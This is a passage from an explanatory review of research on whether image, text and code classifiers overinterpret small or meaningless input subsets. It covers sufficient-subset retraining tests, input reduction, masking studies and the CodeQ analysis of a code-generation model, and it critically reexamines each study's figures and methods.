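C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the masked image. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is the total information the masked image gives about the class. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is what the pixel values add once the mask is known, and I(C; M) is the information the mask gives by itself. The last term subtracts anything the mask would still add once the masked image is known. If every masked pixel has the same fixed value, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and the total includes all the information the mask leaks about the class.

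Carter and colleagues filled the masked pixels with a fixed value, using the same dataset and a similar network, but they don't report training a network on the masks alone. Their random subsets can't replace that control, because random positions carry no information about the label. The gap between 94.96% and 51.27% therefore combines the effect of more informative pixel values with the effect of any label information in the pixels' positions.

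How much information leaks through the mask is harder to estimate. Rong and colleagues made the mask less visible by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With the top-ranked 10% of pixels kept, this lowered accuracy after retraining from 76.9% to 72.8% for the ranking method that produced the most revealing masks. Filling the gaps with a generative network instead lowered it to 68.7%. Hiding the mask therefore reduced accuracy by 4 to 8 points, leaving most of it intact.

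This is only a rough guide to the earlier study. The masks came from importance rankings instead of the SIS search, which tests pixels in combination and may leak more or less. The generative network sometimes added details not in the photograph. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the correction alone does not remove sensitivity to the mask's shape.

### Two results that seem to conflict

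In defence of real patterns, Carter and colleagues point out that subsets selected with one kind of network can train another kind. They tried all six pairings of different networks on CIFAR-10, and in each case the accuracy was close to what the first network's own design achieved on the same pixels. They infer that the pixels hold predictive information that does not depend on the network used to find them. Here are those results, with the whole-image accuracies in the last row for comparison:

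| Network used to select the pixels | ResNet20 after retraining | ResNet18 after retraining | VGG16 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| None (whole images) | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |

The subsets clearly carry information that other networks can learn. But a network's accuracy on them depends almost entirely on which network the search used to select the pixels. The small ResNet20 gets 92.52% on whole photographs, but 94.88% on the 5% of pixels that the search selected with ResNet18, which brings it to ResNet18's level.

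The same happened on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. On the whole corrupted images, ResNet20 scored 69.4% and ResNet18 scored 75.1%. ResNet20 also scored 75.1% when given only ResNet18's pixel subsets of those images.

The simplest explanation is that the new networks learned to infer the original network's prediction from the selected pixels. That information might lie in the pixels' positions, in their colours, or in the removal of everything that pointed to a different class. The training conditions also support this explanation, because the networks trained on whole images had randomly cropped and flipped copies, which usually help, and the new networks matched them without any.

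Carter and colleagues selected pixels by the predicted class rather than the true one, to avoid adding information about the right answer to images that the network got wrong. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that this helps, because a selection based only on the input cannot, on average, make the true label more predictable than the whole input does. But the proof compares the selection with everything an ideal classifier could extract from the photograph, so the selection might still put a better network's conclusion in a form that a weaker network can use.

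Jethani and colleagues also prove that selecting features by the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is, because the selection may leave out evidence against it. In their example, a hospital note includes "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" could raise the patient's apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

The other result is harder to explain by a pattern that every network learns. Carter and colleagues took the 5% pixel subsets selected with one ResNet18, which that network classified with 94.8% accuracy, and showed them to other networks trained on whole photographs. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but a different random starting point, got 25.8%. ResNet20 got 29.2% and VGG16 got 27.5%. These scores were only a little higher than the 19.2% of the four human participants, who also knew what whole objects look like and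 saw pixels selected with a different network.

Carter and colleagues' explanation is that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the label, and each network comes to rely on its own. Later work makes this plausible. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for minimal sufficient sets of pixels in 15 ImageNet classifiers and found little overlap between different designs. The average overlap for pairs of designs ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical sets. An audio recording probably also has several sufficient sets of frequencies, according to *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026).

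A leak would also explain both results. A new network trained on the selected pixels can learn how the selection encodes the label, while a network that wasn't trained on such selections can't use that information. Both explanations may be partly right. A mask-only control on the SIS subsets would help separate them, but nobody seems to have published one. The retraining test shows that the selected pixels predict the label, but not how much of that predictive power they had before the selection.

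Retraining on the selected subsets also gives little evidence of what the original network relied on when it classified whole images. The retrained ResNet18 networks scored only 20.9% on whole images. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may not use the same features as networks trained on whole images.

### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

The claim that an ordinary classifier overinterprets still depends on testing it with masked images, which are out-of-distribution for it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) develop this objection for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They imagine training a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explaining its judgements by replacing each word with a special mask token. The mask token never appeared in the training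 data, so the data doesn't determine how the model responds to it. The response depends largely on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. People expect an explanation to describe what a model learned from its data, but this one would partly describe those accidents.

Image networks seem to have this problem. The three networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments are convolutional, which means they scan a picture with small learned filters. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part of an image, no matter which part, could make such networks output the wrong class. The networks seemed to rely more on the pattern of the masking than on the remaining pixels. If so, an original network might respond to the shape of the blank area even before anyone trains a new one.

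Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train models on partial inputs as well as complete ones. They added a second copy of each training example with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on incomplete text. Because the tokens were chosen at random, the gaps in the training examples can't reveal the label.

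The effect of training on partial inputs on sufficient subsets varied by dataset. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the best search method found subsets that left an ordinarily trained model 1.7 points more confident than the full text did. After training on partial inputs, the best subsets left the model 14.2 points less confident than the full text did, so some of the apparent sufficiency had come from how the model handled unfamiliar input. On four other datasets the change was small, which shows that a model can still make confident predictions from a fraction of the text after this training.

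But the remedy changes the model under study. If someone asks why a deployed classifier called a picture a ship, an answer from a differently trained classifier may not apply. Hase and colleagues make this point about other proposals, saying that with familiar inputs "we would be talking about a different model". They solve this by training the model on partial inputs before deployment, so that the model being explained is the one deployed. Vafa and colleagues independently developed an equivalent method for the rationales described earlier.

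*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on a mixture of masked and complete text caused no loss of performance. It also tested models with every token masked, so that only the length of the text remained. Normally trained models then did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class, a clear sign that the masked inputs disrupted their predictions. Models trained with masking did not have this problem.

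As a different compromise, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) leaves the deployed model unchanged, fine-tunes a copy on randomly masked inputs, and uses the copy to judge explanations of the original. It also limits how much of an input is removed during the test to the share removed in training. This avoids both strange inputs and masks that leak information, but it measures the copy's behaviour, not the original's.

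Either remedy could show whether a network that has learned to handle missing pixels still gives confident answers from a meaningless 5% of an image's pixels. That is more useful to know than whether the original CIFAR-10 networks overinterpreted ordinary photographs, which neither remedy would settle.

### Do wrong answers rest on smaller subsets?

Carter and colleagues also found that, for all three CIFAR-10 networks, the pixel subsets behind correct predictions were larger on average than those behind wrong ones. This held at every confidence threshold they tried and on the corrupted images. The result is surprising because the networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, which should mean that fewer pixels could be removed before confidence fell to the threshold. The researchers suggest that reliance on small, meaningless patterns may be causing errors.

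Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where wrong predictions needed more of the image than right ones. The difference was about 2.6 percentage points of the image's area after they adjusted for differences between the models. For EVA Giant, a model with a billion parameters, wrong predictions needed 6.5% of the image on average and right ones needed 5.2%. A smaller check on the Caltech-256 dataset gave a similar difference.

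The methods differ enough that both findings could be correct. Kelly and colleagues' search starts with large regions of the picture, narrows them down, and accepts a set of pixels as soon as the model gives its original top label again, however low its confidence. Carter and colleagues compared only images that a network had classified with at least the threshold confidence. Low-confidence predictions change easily when pixels are removed, so including them may explain why Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for wrong answers. Either way, a small subset does not reliably indicate that a prediction is wrong.

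### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tested two ways to reduce overinterpretation. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, in this case five ResNet18s trained from different random starting points. Input dropout sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero in every image, during both training and testing. Both made the sufficient subsets larger. Their effects on accuracy were less alike:

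| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet18 | 95.17% | 75.08% | 88.89% |
| Five ResNet18s averaged | 96.07% | 77.00% | 90.30% |
| One ResNet18 with input dropout | 94.15% | 80.35% | 86.28% |

The ensemble improved slightly on all three test sets. Input dropout gained more than 5 points on corrupted images but lost 2.6 on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that other researchers collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10. VGG16 lost 5.2 points on that set. If dropout had broken the network's dependence on quirks of CIFAR-10, it should have helped most on new photographs. The results fit a simpler explanation, that training with missing pixels makes a network more tolerant of noise and similar damage.

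Carter and colleagues use subset size as evidence that ensembling and training with dropout reduce overinterpretation. People did better when they saw more pixels, so they reason that a network with larger subsets probably uses more meaningful content. But the human test added pixels to the same images. They did not test whether people could recognise the subsets from an ensemble or a network trained with dropout.

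An ensemble's subsets would be larger than a single network's even if every pattern in them were meaningless. The ensemble averages its networks' predictions, so it is confident only when several of them are. Since each network responds to different pixels, the subset has to include enough pixels to make several networks confident at once. Examples from Carter and colleagues show that the ensemble's subsets include pixels from its members' subsets.

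Subset size can also change when the learned patterns stay the same. Carter and colleagues recalibrated the networks by temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number to make its confidence more realistic without changing the ranking of the classes. The subsets still looked meaningless, but for ResNet18 their average size grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, although only 23 images still reached 99% confidence, down from 9,048.

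A tiny subset can still make sense. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which uses a different method to find small sufficient regions, reduced a photograph of an otter to about 2% of its pixels. These pixels were mainly on the face and fur, and the classifier still gave the same label with high confidence. Among the models that Kelly and colleagues compared, EVA Giant needed 5.4% of the image on average and was right 89.4% of the time, while Inception V3 needed 23.9% and was right 80.0% of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the very small sets may indicate overfitting, but these accuracies don't suggest it.

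Carter and colleagues recommend ensembles or input dropout for high-stakes uses, but they don't consider either a substitute for better training data. Accuracy alone is a reasonable argument for ensembles. To show that either method makes a network rely on more meaningful features, researchers would have to ask people what they see in the new subsets.

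## Reduced and masked inputs in text and software engineering models

People can judge a shortened sentence more easily than scattered pixels because they can read what is left. In 2018, Feng and colleagues used this to check whether the inputs left by input reduction still made sense to people. They used three tasks, including SQuAD, the source of the Tesla question. In SNLI, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In VQA, a model answers a question about a photograph. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or photograph whole.

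The average SQuAD question shrank to 2.27 words, the average VQA question to 2.30 and the average SNLI hypothesis to 1.50. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one SNLI example, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model labelled the pair a contradiction with confidence 0.977. When the hypothesis was cut to "dancing", the model kept that label with confidence 0.706, even though the word agrees with the premise.

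For each task, the researchers took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers saw the original inputs and another saw the reduced ones. The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | People's score on original inputs | People's score on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|
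| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The model was right on all of these reduced inputs because the procedure started from correct answers and stopped before any of them changed. The drop in human accuracy is the useful result, and it varied a lot. Human accuracy on neutral examples hardly changed, probably because "neutral" is a sensible answer when a hypothesis says too little to judge. On contradictions, people still scored far above the 33% expected from guessing, so the remaining words must often have given a real reason for the answer. For example, if the premise describes people dancing, the word "sleeping" alone contradicts it. The evidence that input reduction leaves nonsense is strongest for SQuAD and for entailment.

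In a further test, workers saw an original input and two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose which version they preferred. They preferred the one from input reduction between 42% and 62% of the time, depending on the task, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Overconfidence, or a pattern in the data?

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training rewards a model for giving the right label a high probability on complete inputs but doesn't train it to lower its confidence when an input stops making sense. To test whether overfitting late in training was the cause, they ran input reduction on copies of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the data. The early copies gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have helped.

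The dataset may also be responsible. Feng and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that SNLI hypotheses contain artefacts that let a model learn the labels without seeing the premises. They consider this secondary, but one of their results fits it well. They gave 50 reduced inputs for each SNLI label to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, pixel subsets mostly failed to transfer from one network to another.

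Such high agreement suggests that both models had learned similar links between particular words and labels, which would have come from the training data. Overconfidence would then explain why the models were so sure, but their choice of label would come from the dataset. This remains a guess without a retraining test like the one on CIFAR-10.

### Training a model to be unsure

The remedy in the 2018 study follows from its explanation. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the training examples, collected the results, and fine-tuned the model to be uncertain about them. The training maximises this quantity:

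```
sum of log f(y | x) over normal examples
  + λ × sum of H(f(y | x̃)) over reduced examples
```

The first line rewards correct answers on normal examples x. In the second, x̃ is a reduced example and H is entropy, which is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability. With three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.16 bits, while three equal probabilities have about 1.58 bits. λ sets the weight given to entropy.

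| Task | Model accuracy on whole inputs | Average words left after reduction | People's score on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 27.7 → 32.4 (entailment) |
| VQA | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in its answer fell from 0.91 to 0.52. Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed. Fine-tuning on inputs randomly shortened to the same lengths did not make the reduced inputs longer, so the model had not simply learned to give short questions low confidence.

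The improvement in people's scores is harder to interpret because longer fragments contain more words. The comparison with random deletion controls for this by using versions of the same length. On SQuAD, the share of choices that favoured input reduction rose from 53.7% to 62.8%. On entailment it rose from 42.3% to 50.6%, so people still saw no difference between the model's chosen words and random ones. Even on SQuAD, where the remedy worked best, people scored almost 30 points lower than on complete questions.

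### Masking in the software engineering study

Li and colleagues brought the term overinterpretation to language models in a study of two systems for each of three software tasks. DeepCS and CodeBERT search for code that matches an English query, a Transformer-based system and CODE-NN write short summaries of code, and HINDBR and DWEN detect duplicate bug reports. The researchers trained each system on complete data and on data with 15%, 40% or 80% masked, and report that even 80% masking reduced performance by no more than 10%.

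Their own results contradict that figure. The table gives one measure per system. METEOR scores a summary by comparing it with a human-written one. F1 here combines the share of flagged reports that are duplicates with the share of duplicates found.

| System | Measure | Complete data | 80% masked | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCS | Right code in top ten results | 0.89 | 0.77 | −12 | −13% |
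| CodeBERT | Score on Python | 0.86 | 0.82 | −4 | −5% |
| Transformer-based | METEOR | 0.26 | 0.28 | +2 | +8% |
| CODE-NN | METEOR | 0.17 | 0.10 | −7 | −41% |
| HINDBR | F1 | 0.87 | 0.78 | −9 | −10% |
| DWEN | F1 | 0.78 | 0.68 | −10 | −13% |

The claim holds for CodeBERT, which lost at most 4 points in any of six programming languages, and for the Transformer-based system, which improved. It fails for DeepCS whether "10%" means points or a relative loss. It holds for CODE-NN only if "10%" means points, and masking still substantially hurt this summariser, which lost two-fifths of its METEOR score.

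A more serious problem is that the masking probably affected only the training data. Li and colleagues write that the search models found the right code "after entering a masked query", which would mean masking at test time. But they describe masking only the training data, and their tables list the masking rates under "pre-training". The journal version, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Do Pretrained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, is more explicit that the researchers pre-trained the models again on masked data, then fine-tuned them on each task. Neither version describes a step that masks the test inputs.

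If the test inputs were whole, the scores do not show overinterpretation, because a model pre-trained on heavily masked text may still use the full text at test time. A test for overinterpretation has to give the model masked text when it makes its prediction. The tables also contain no confidence values, and it is unclear what a masking rate in pre-training means for systems such as DeepCS and GPT, which do not learn by filling in masked words.

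### What high masking rates in pre-training show

Li and colleagues took their training method from a study that reached a different conclusion from similar scores. BERT learns language by predicting hidden words, and its designers chose to hide 15% of the tokens. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) pre-trained models the size of the larger BERT with several masking rates and fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks with complete sentences. These tasks included MNLI, a sentence-comparison task like SNLI, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

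| Tokens masked in pre-training | Perplexity | MNLI | QNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.7 | 84.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 69.4 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 1,141.4 | 80.8 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| No pre-training | – | 61.5 | 60.9 | 10.8 |

The model pre-trained with 80% masking had a perplexity of 1,141, roughly equivalent to picking among 1,141 equally likely tokens for each gap, so it could not restore the missing text. It still kept about 96% of the MNLI score of the model trained with 15% masking. Fine-tuning accounts for some of that score, since a model with no pre-training reached 61.5. Pre-training with 15% masking added 22.7 points to that baseline, and pre-training with 80% masking added 19.3, or 85% as much.

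Wettig and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from such sparse text which words tend to occur near one another. With 80% of a 128-token passage masked, about 26 tokens remain, with their positions visible. The team also explain that 40% masking can work better than 15% because, although losing context makes learning harder, the model has more words to predict and so more to learn from. They separated the two effects by varying one while holding the other fixed. When the model predicted 40% of the tokens but had only 5% hidden at a time, its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.9%. When it had 40% hidden and predicted only half of those, accuracy fell to 83.7%.

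So the missing text did harm the models, but the additional predictions made up for it. Li and colleagues read the small effect of masking in their own experiments as a sign that models learn from meaningless remnants. The results of Wettig and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation, that a model can learn useful things about language from incomplete text and later apply them to complete sentences. Wettig and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuned models adapt to uncorrupted sentences.

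### Sufficient subsets, surveys and remedies

Li and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to a test of overinterpretation. They used the SIS search to extract small subsets of the data, trained models on these subsets, and reported scores near those of models trained on complete data. This resembles the retraining test on CIFAR-10, which used randomly chosen pixels as a control. The closest equivalent to that control here is training with 80% masking. For XLNet, training on the SIS subsets gave lower scores than training with 80% masking on seven of eight language tasks and the same score on the eighth. On MNLI, for example, the SIS subsets gave 0.86 and 80% masking gave 0.91. The comparison is rough because the SIS subsets may well have been smaller, but it doesn't suggest that the search found unusually predictive text.

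One of the examples also counts against the argument. The query "Read a text file line by line" was reduced to "red" and "lin". Li and colleagues describe these fragments as incomprehensible, but they name "read" and "line" as the words a person would rely on, and the search kept three of the four letters in each. If a model found the right code from "red" and "lin", it probably used traces of the most meaningful words in the query.

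Li and colleagues tested whether developers could understand masked queries by surveying five people with more than five years of experience. None of them understood the query "L the ON" or found the code it was meant to retrieve. For the journal version, 20 developers each chose five masked queries from a set of 20. Seventeen said they could not understand the queries, and four identified the right code.

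The larger survey is better evidence that heavy masking makes queries unreadable. Showing a gap between people and models would also require the models' scores on the same masked queries, which the survey's report doesn't include. Twelve of the 20 developers said that tools such as code search had led to errors with serious consequences, but the survey didn't establish whether overinterpretation caused any of these errors.

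One of the two remedies Li and colleagues propose is whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together so that training text no longer contains fragments such as "lin". This makes the remaining text easier to read, but the evidence that it reduces overinterpretation consists of QNLI scores, which measure accuracy rather than what a model relies on. XLNet scored lower with whole-word masking (0.91, 0.90 and 0.87 at the three masking rates) than with ordinary masking (0.94, 0.92 and 0.91).

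Their other remedy is ensembling, which raised accuracy and made the sufficient subsets larger. As with the image networks, larger subsets do not show that their patterns are more meaningful. Li and colleagues also report that a sufficient subset for one model is rarely sufficient for another. This can be consistent with the 81.3% agreement on reduced SNLI inputs because agreement only requires the same top label out of three, whereas a sufficient subset must also push the model's confidence above a threshold.

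### Cutting programs down

Two other groups gave shortened inputs to already trained models, which the masking experiments apparently did not do. Both groups used delta debugging, which later researchers applied to prompts.

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, began with models that guess the name of a Java method from its contents. One of them, Code2Vec, correctly predicted the name "onCreate" for a method that sets up a screen in an Android app. Rabin and colleagues deleted characters for as long as the prediction stayed the same and the code remained grammatical. They ended with this:

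```
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The model's confidence in the name was 1.0 for the original, fell to 0.46 during the reduction, and rose to 0.79 for the remnant. The reduction removed every reference to Android except the call to another method named "onCreate". The remnant looks like nonsense, but that call is a good reason to predict the name. A method that overrides one of the same name in a parent class often calls the parent's version, so a programmer would make the same guess. The model took a shortcut that a person can recognise, so this is not overinterpretation in the narrow sense.

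Rabin and colleagues also tested models that find misused variables in Python code, where a programmer has typed one variable's name in place of another's. A model has to point to the mistake and to the correct variable. Since it can only point to variables that are present, the researchers kept all of them and let the search delete any other token, including brackets, colons and keywords. On average, the search removed 93.6% of these other tokens for a recurrent network and 89.4% for a transformer without changing correct answers. This suggests the models relied on very little of the punctuation.

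The remnants were very hard to read, but they still contained clues to the bugs. One function uses the variable "mtime" where it should use "name", before assigning "mtime" a value. The recurrent network's remnant kept the wrong call, and the transformer's kept the later line that assigns the value. Rabin and colleagues say that such shortcuts "still capture meaningful, natural programming patterns", but they worry that the models seem not to use the overall structure of the function. They suggest that training one model on many different tasks might make it use more of a program, but they didn't test this.

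The image studies disagreed on whether wrong predictions rest on smaller subsets of the input than correct ones. Across the four code models, the search removed 62.9% of the tokens for correct predictions and 64.8% for wrong ones, so the amount of code a model needed barely indicated whether its prediction was right.

### When the bug is gone

Deciding whether a remnant is meaningless usually requires a person's judgement. With security bugs, a program can make part of the decision, because software exists that checks code for such bugs. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used this to test whether neural networks that detect vulnerable code really respond to the vulnerability. Their procedure has four steps:

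1. Take a function that contains a known bug and that the detector correctly labels as vulnerable.
2. Delete tokens for as long as the detector keeps its label and the code still compiles.
3. Reject any deletion that creates a new bug.
4. Check whether the shortest version still contains the original bug.

Recall, the usual measure, is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector finds. Suneja and colleagues add signal-aware recall, which counts a find only if the bug is still present after the input is reduced. They tested a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (RNN) and a graph network (GNN) on three datasets. Two of these, s-bAbI and Juliet, consist of artificial examples, and the third contains 6,728 functions from real GitHub projects such as OpenSSL. The last column below shows signal-aware recall divided by recall, which is the share of correct detections where the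 reduced code still contained the bug.

| Dataset | Network | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Correct detections that kept the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | CNN | 95.4% | 58.4% | 61% |
| s-bAbI | RNN | 95.9% | 59.6% | 62% |
| s-bAbI | GNN | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% |
| Juliet | CNN | 99.9% | 77.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | RNN | 98.6% | 76.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | GNN | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GitHub | CNN | 54.9% | 46.2% | 84% |
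| GitHub | RNN | 61.8% | 52.4% | 85% |
| GitHub | GNN | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% |

The fall in recall described in the paper's abstract, from the high 90s to below 60, occurred only for the CNN and RNN on s-bAbI. On real code, recall fell by about 9 points, but those detectors were already poor, with accuracies of 57% to 60%.

The detectors may be somewhat worse than the last column suggests. Suneja and colleagues could not shorten about 14% of the Juliet functions that the CNN had flagged, mostly because the functions needed Windows files that were missing from the researchers' Linux machines. These functions still contain their bugs, so they presumably count in the detector's favour. The researchers therefore treat signal-aware recall as an upper limit.

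In one Juliet example, a function copies 11 items into a buffer that holds 10. The shortest version still declares the buffer and the source text and still contains a loop, but it no longer has the line that copies the items. The CNN still classified it as vulnerable, which is wrong because without the copy nothing overflows the buffer. Showing this error doesn't require judging whether the remaining tokens look meaningful.

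But the search is designed to find such errors. It keeps any shorter program that the detector flags, so it may well end at a harmless program that the detector mistakes for a vulnerable one, if it can reach one. The result shows that the detector can flag code without the bug, but not that the bug had no effect on its prediction for the full function. The search also removed only 39% to 46% of the code on average, so the remaining code is far from meaningless. A detector that responds to a declared space and a loop has probably learned a shortcut based on what vulnerable examples tend to look like in its dataset.

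Suneja and colleagues also give an example in which irrelevant tokens changed a prediction. A graph network with an F1 score of 99 correctly flagged a short s-bAbI program that writes past the end of an array. When they shortened the condition `if (b < a)` to `if (b)`, the network classified the program as safe, although the condition is still true and the faulty write still happens. In a similar program, adding the line `a = 43;` after the faulty write also changed the prediction to safe. The edited programs are ordinary, working code, so the objection that the inputs are unfamiliar is much weaker here.

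More recent work suggests that a symbol that looks meaningless in isolation may still have meaning in context. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) starts from tokens that seem unhelpful but contribute strongly to a prediction, such as "<" when a model identifies a programming language. The study clusters the model's internal representations of tokens and checks which cluster each important token belongs to. In many cases, the cluster had a coherent meaning. This is plausible because a model represents a token together with its context, so the "<" in a comparison can differ from the "<" that opens an HTML tag. However, a language model wrote the cluster descriptions, and a description can sound sensible without reflecting what the classifier used.

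## Which parts of a prompt drive code generation

A model that writes code makes a new prediction at every token, and whether a bracket or a line break is good evidence depends on what the model is predicting. Khati and colleagues base their claim that codeparrot-small overinterprets on thousands of these predictions. Their method, CodeQ, finds the earlier tokens behind each prediction and counts which kinds occur most often. They presented it at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026. An earlier version of the study, *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025), describes some of the steps and results in more detail.

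### How CodeQ works

Codeparrot-small has 110 million parameters, learned from about 5 million Python samples from GitHub, and reads at most 1,024 tokens at once. CodeQ has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on incomplete text, so that it can handle the fragments it will see in the next step. The researchers trained it for 60,000 more steps on its original data with random tokens left out, a technique called word dropout.
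2. Find a rationale for each generated token with Vafa and colleagues' greedy search. The rationale can include tokens from the prompt and from the code generated so far.
3. Assign each token to a category. A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a program, labels code as loops, conditionals, punctuation and so on. A separate tool labels English words as nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech.
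4. Combine the results from many programs into one table of source categories (the tokens in the rationales) and target categories (the tokens they helped to predict).

Because of the first step, the results describe a fine-tuned copy of codeparrot-small rather than the released version.

For each token in a rationale, CodeQ also records the probability that the model gives the target once that token joins the rationale, so the value depends on the tokens already chosen. Suppose a line break alone gives "else" a probability of 0.02, and adding "if" raises it to 0.30. CodeQ would record 0.02 for the line break and 0.30 for "if", although 0.30 is the probability given both tokens. The search picks the best single token first, so "if" alone can't have given "else" a probability above 0.02.

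The researchers used four types of prompt, built from Python methods in popular GitHub projects:

| Prompt type | What the model received |
|---|---|
| 1 | The start of a method, cut off at a random point |
| 2 | An English description and the start of the method |
| 3 | An English description and the method's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs |
| 4 | An English description only |

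One example description is for code that returns whether a point lies inside a region of a chart. The researchers used 100 prompts of each type and repeated the process 30 times per prompt, which gave 3,000 sequences per type and 12,000 in total.

They also applied CodeQ to BART-large, a model that reads one text and writes another, as it wrote tests for Java methods. Here the categories were parts of the Java file, such as the method under test, the class's fields and its constructors. According to the study's online appendix, WM-SEMERU's *Why is Accuracy Not Enough for Interpretability?*, the method under test mattered more than the other parts, and fields affected only a few kinds of target. This is desirable, since a test should depend mainly on the code it tests. The study's claim about overinterpretation comes from the Python model.

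### What the model picked most often

These are the published figures for three of the roughly 30 categories:

| Category | Times chosen | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | about 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |

The search picked punctuation about 110 times as often as conditionals and 140 times as often as loops. The counts in the paper's text differ from those in its table, so the rough scale is more reliable than the exact ratios.

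The median probabilities are in the opposite order, with punctuation lowest and loops highest. This could mean that a loop keyword is stronger evidence than a comma when the model uses it, or that loop keywords tend to be added to a rationale late, when the tokens already chosen have raised the probability.

The medians for rare categories may also rest on few independent cases. If the table pools all 30 repetitions, 328 conditionals come to about 11 per repetition, and repetitions of the same prompt are likely to resemble one another. To analyze dependencies, the researchers used bootstrapping, resampling existing values until each category had at least 100. Resampling can show how uncertain an estimate is, but it doesn't add evidence about how the model uses loops.

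Results for a rare category can be unstable. In the earlier version, English particles such as "at" were among the least frequent rationales, although the abstract says they strongly affect the generation of conditionals. They had minimal influence with the first prompt type, which contains little English, and their values varied widely with the second.

The largest category in the published table is "errors", not punctuation. The name is misleading because the category doesn't consist of programming mistakes. CodeQ parses the whole sequence as Python, so the parser marks English sentences as errors. Palacio and colleagues confirm that method descriptions end up in this category, yet they list errors alongside indentation and punctuation as "meaningless" rationales. In the fourth prompt type, only the description specifies what to write, so a model that relies on it is doing what the user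 wants.

The researchers repeated the analysis with the descriptions labelled as English and report that this didn't affect the distribution of rationales. Calling the category meaningless still makes little sense without knowing how much of it is description and how much is broken code.

It is also unclear how often the model used indentation. Khati and colleagues give indentation as their main example of a shallow cue that the model favours, and the earlier version of the paper lists it among the most frequent rationales. But the published frequency table has no row for it. A broader category may include indentation, in which case the table gives no separate figure for it.

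### Why the counts need a base rate

Punctuation is everywhere in code, so even a search that picked tokens at random would pick a lot of it. To show that a model favours punctuation, the researchers would need to compare how often the search chose it with how often it was available. A simple measure of this is enrichment:

```
enrichment = category's share of rationale tokens
             / category's share of context tokens
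```

A value of 1 is what random selection would give on average. A higher value means that the search picked the category more often than chance, and a lower one means less often. Here is an invented example with 1,000 context tokens, from which the search picks 200:

| Category | Tokens in context | Tokens in rationales | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 400 (40%) | 60 (30%) | 0.75 |
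| Conditionals | 10 (1%) | 6 (3%) | 3.0 |
| Everything else | 590 (59%) | 134 (67%) | 1.1 |

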